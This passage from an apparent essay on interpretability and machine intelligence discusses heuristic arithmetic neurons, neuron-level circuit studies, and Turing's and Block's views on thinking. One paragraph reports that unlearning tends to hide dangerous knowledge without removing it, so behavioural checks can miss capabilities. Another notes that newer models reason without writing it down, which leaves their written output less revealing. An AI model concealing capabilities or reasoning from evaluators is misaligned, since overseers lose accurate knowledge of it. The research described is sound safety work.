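A machine may also do something between memorising and following a general method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models, all now old, and concluded that they did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a narrow rule that applies to some problems and makes certain answers a little more likely. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Meta's Llama 3 8B was active because the answer lay between 150 and 180.

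Narrow rules can together pick out a single answer. Suppose the answer to a subtraction problem is 158. One rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three, so the rules together give the right answer even though none of them performs subtraction.

About 200 neurons in each layer, or 3,200 across 16 layers, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each type of problem. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. There are more than 500,000 subtraction problems with whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and no negative answers, so a neuron had to help with many problems, and the model could not have been using a table with one neuron for each answer.

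Nikankin and colleagues tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons for one kind of rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the rule covered, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the problems it covered because other rules supported the same answers. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the researchers chose rule neurons to match each problem. Switching off 25 of these per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen rule neurons did much less damage.

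The rules did not always produce the right answer. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had slightly more matching rules than those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer less support. In Choi's terms, the model neither memorised subtraction nor fully knew it. Its method could solve problems it had never seen, but not all of them reliably.

This result partly resembles what tracing showed in Claude. Claude also combined a rough size with an exact last digit, and neither was enough by itself. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) connects such findings with behaviour. Its main result is that models are more likely to carry their arithmetic over from one format to another when the same circuits serve both. If so, inspecting a model could help predict how it will do on a transfer test.

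### Single neurons and hidden knowledge

Lindsey and colleagues replaced neurons with features because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are easier to understand than that suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tasks depend on about as few neurons as features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the earlier evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things.

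*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time, and its output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

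They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. Even simple recall in these models is therefore unlike the lookup in Block's machine, where someone could erase one stored reply without affecting the others. The distinction between stored and computed answers is less clear in a real network than in the thought experiment.

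A second study suggests that a model can score badly on questions it has the knowledge to answer. Developers sometimes train models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and check the result by asking questions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons before and after this training and found that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Inspection can therefore reveal a capacity that is missing from a model's behaviour record, as well as show that a good record depends on memory.

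It is less clear how simple large models are inside. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter at a time. When they switched off all but the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts they tested of one model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

A follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times higher. A larger model may therefore need a smaller share of its neurons and still be much harder to explain in full. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading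 companies knows whether these techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

### How much the evidence can bear

Internal evidence still depends on behaviour. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the field relies heavily on methods that identify parts by their causal effect on what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important check on their explanations. A sceptic could say that these researchers are still running behavioural tests, but with access to the model's internals.

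Being able to alter the inside of a machine makes a large difference. Two machines that give identical answers to every question can give different answers once somebody damages or alters the same kind of part in each. Pfungst learnt more about the horse Clever Hans by blocking his view of the questioner than he could have by setting more sums, and swapping features inside a machine can similarly reveal more than asking it further questions.

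A more serious problem is that researchers have explained only a small part of any large model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are a biased selection of successes. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words took a few hours. We can't assume that the unexplained cases work like the explained ones. A calculation with clear steps is probably easier to find than a jumble of remembered fragments, so the examples may make models look more methodical than they are. Thorndike thought anecdotes about dogs similarly made dogs look cleverer than they were.

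The tools can also miss a method that is there. Researchers who studied how a network multiplies on a clock face found a confusing mixture of frequencies and thought the process was less interpretable than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were confused because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the right tool, one can see that the network converts multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a clock with 7 positions, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Failing to find a method inside a machine is therefore weak evidence that it has none, just as a compressor's failure to shorten the digits of π doesn't show that they are random.

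Researchers' expectations also affect the results. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise. Better tools may reduce these problems, but some researchers no longer have a complete explanation as their immediate goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks fully to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about how it reached its answer.

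### Turing's donkey-work

Even a complete explanation might not settle whether a machine is intelligent. In January 1952 the BBC recorded *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, Jefferson, Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In a passage that Maguire and colleagues quote, Turing remarked that once people can see the causes and effects at work in a brain, they no longer regard the process as thinking but as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". He said one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand, in which case making a thinking machine would mean making one that did interesting things without our really understanding how.

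Jefferson took this to be about not knowing how a machine was built. Turing corrected him, saying that the engineers knew the wiring of their computer but it still sometimes did something they hadn't expected. They could have predicted it in principle, but this was usually too much trouble.

Block thought that internal processing determines whether behaviour is intelligent, which suggests that we should look inside a machine before judging whether it is intelligent. Turing's remark suggests that looking inside will bias us against calling it intelligent. Both could be right, because Block's claim is about what intelligence depends on and Turing's is about how people react.

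Turing's suggestion would have odd results if used as a definition. The small network that adds on a clock face would have stopped thinking when Nanda and colleagues explained it, although nothing inside it had changed. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, it would follow that people had never been thinking, or that they had just stopped. The remark is more useful as a warning that a mechanism may seem unintelligent only because we now understand it.

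Block's objection to the lookup table, by contrast, depends on what the mechanism does, not on how well we understand it. The table needs a separate entry for every conversation. The network with the dials doesn't have this defect, since it uses one method for all 12,769 questions, including those left out of its training. But it can do nothing else, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent, so calculating an answer is not enough for intelligence.

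Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better candidate. It used the same mechanism for addition in sums and journal dates, and it combined separate facts to find a state capital. This is closer to the "richness" that Block said his machine lacked. But he never said how much richness is required, and there is no agreed list of the mechanisms that would qualify, so two people could accept the same account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.
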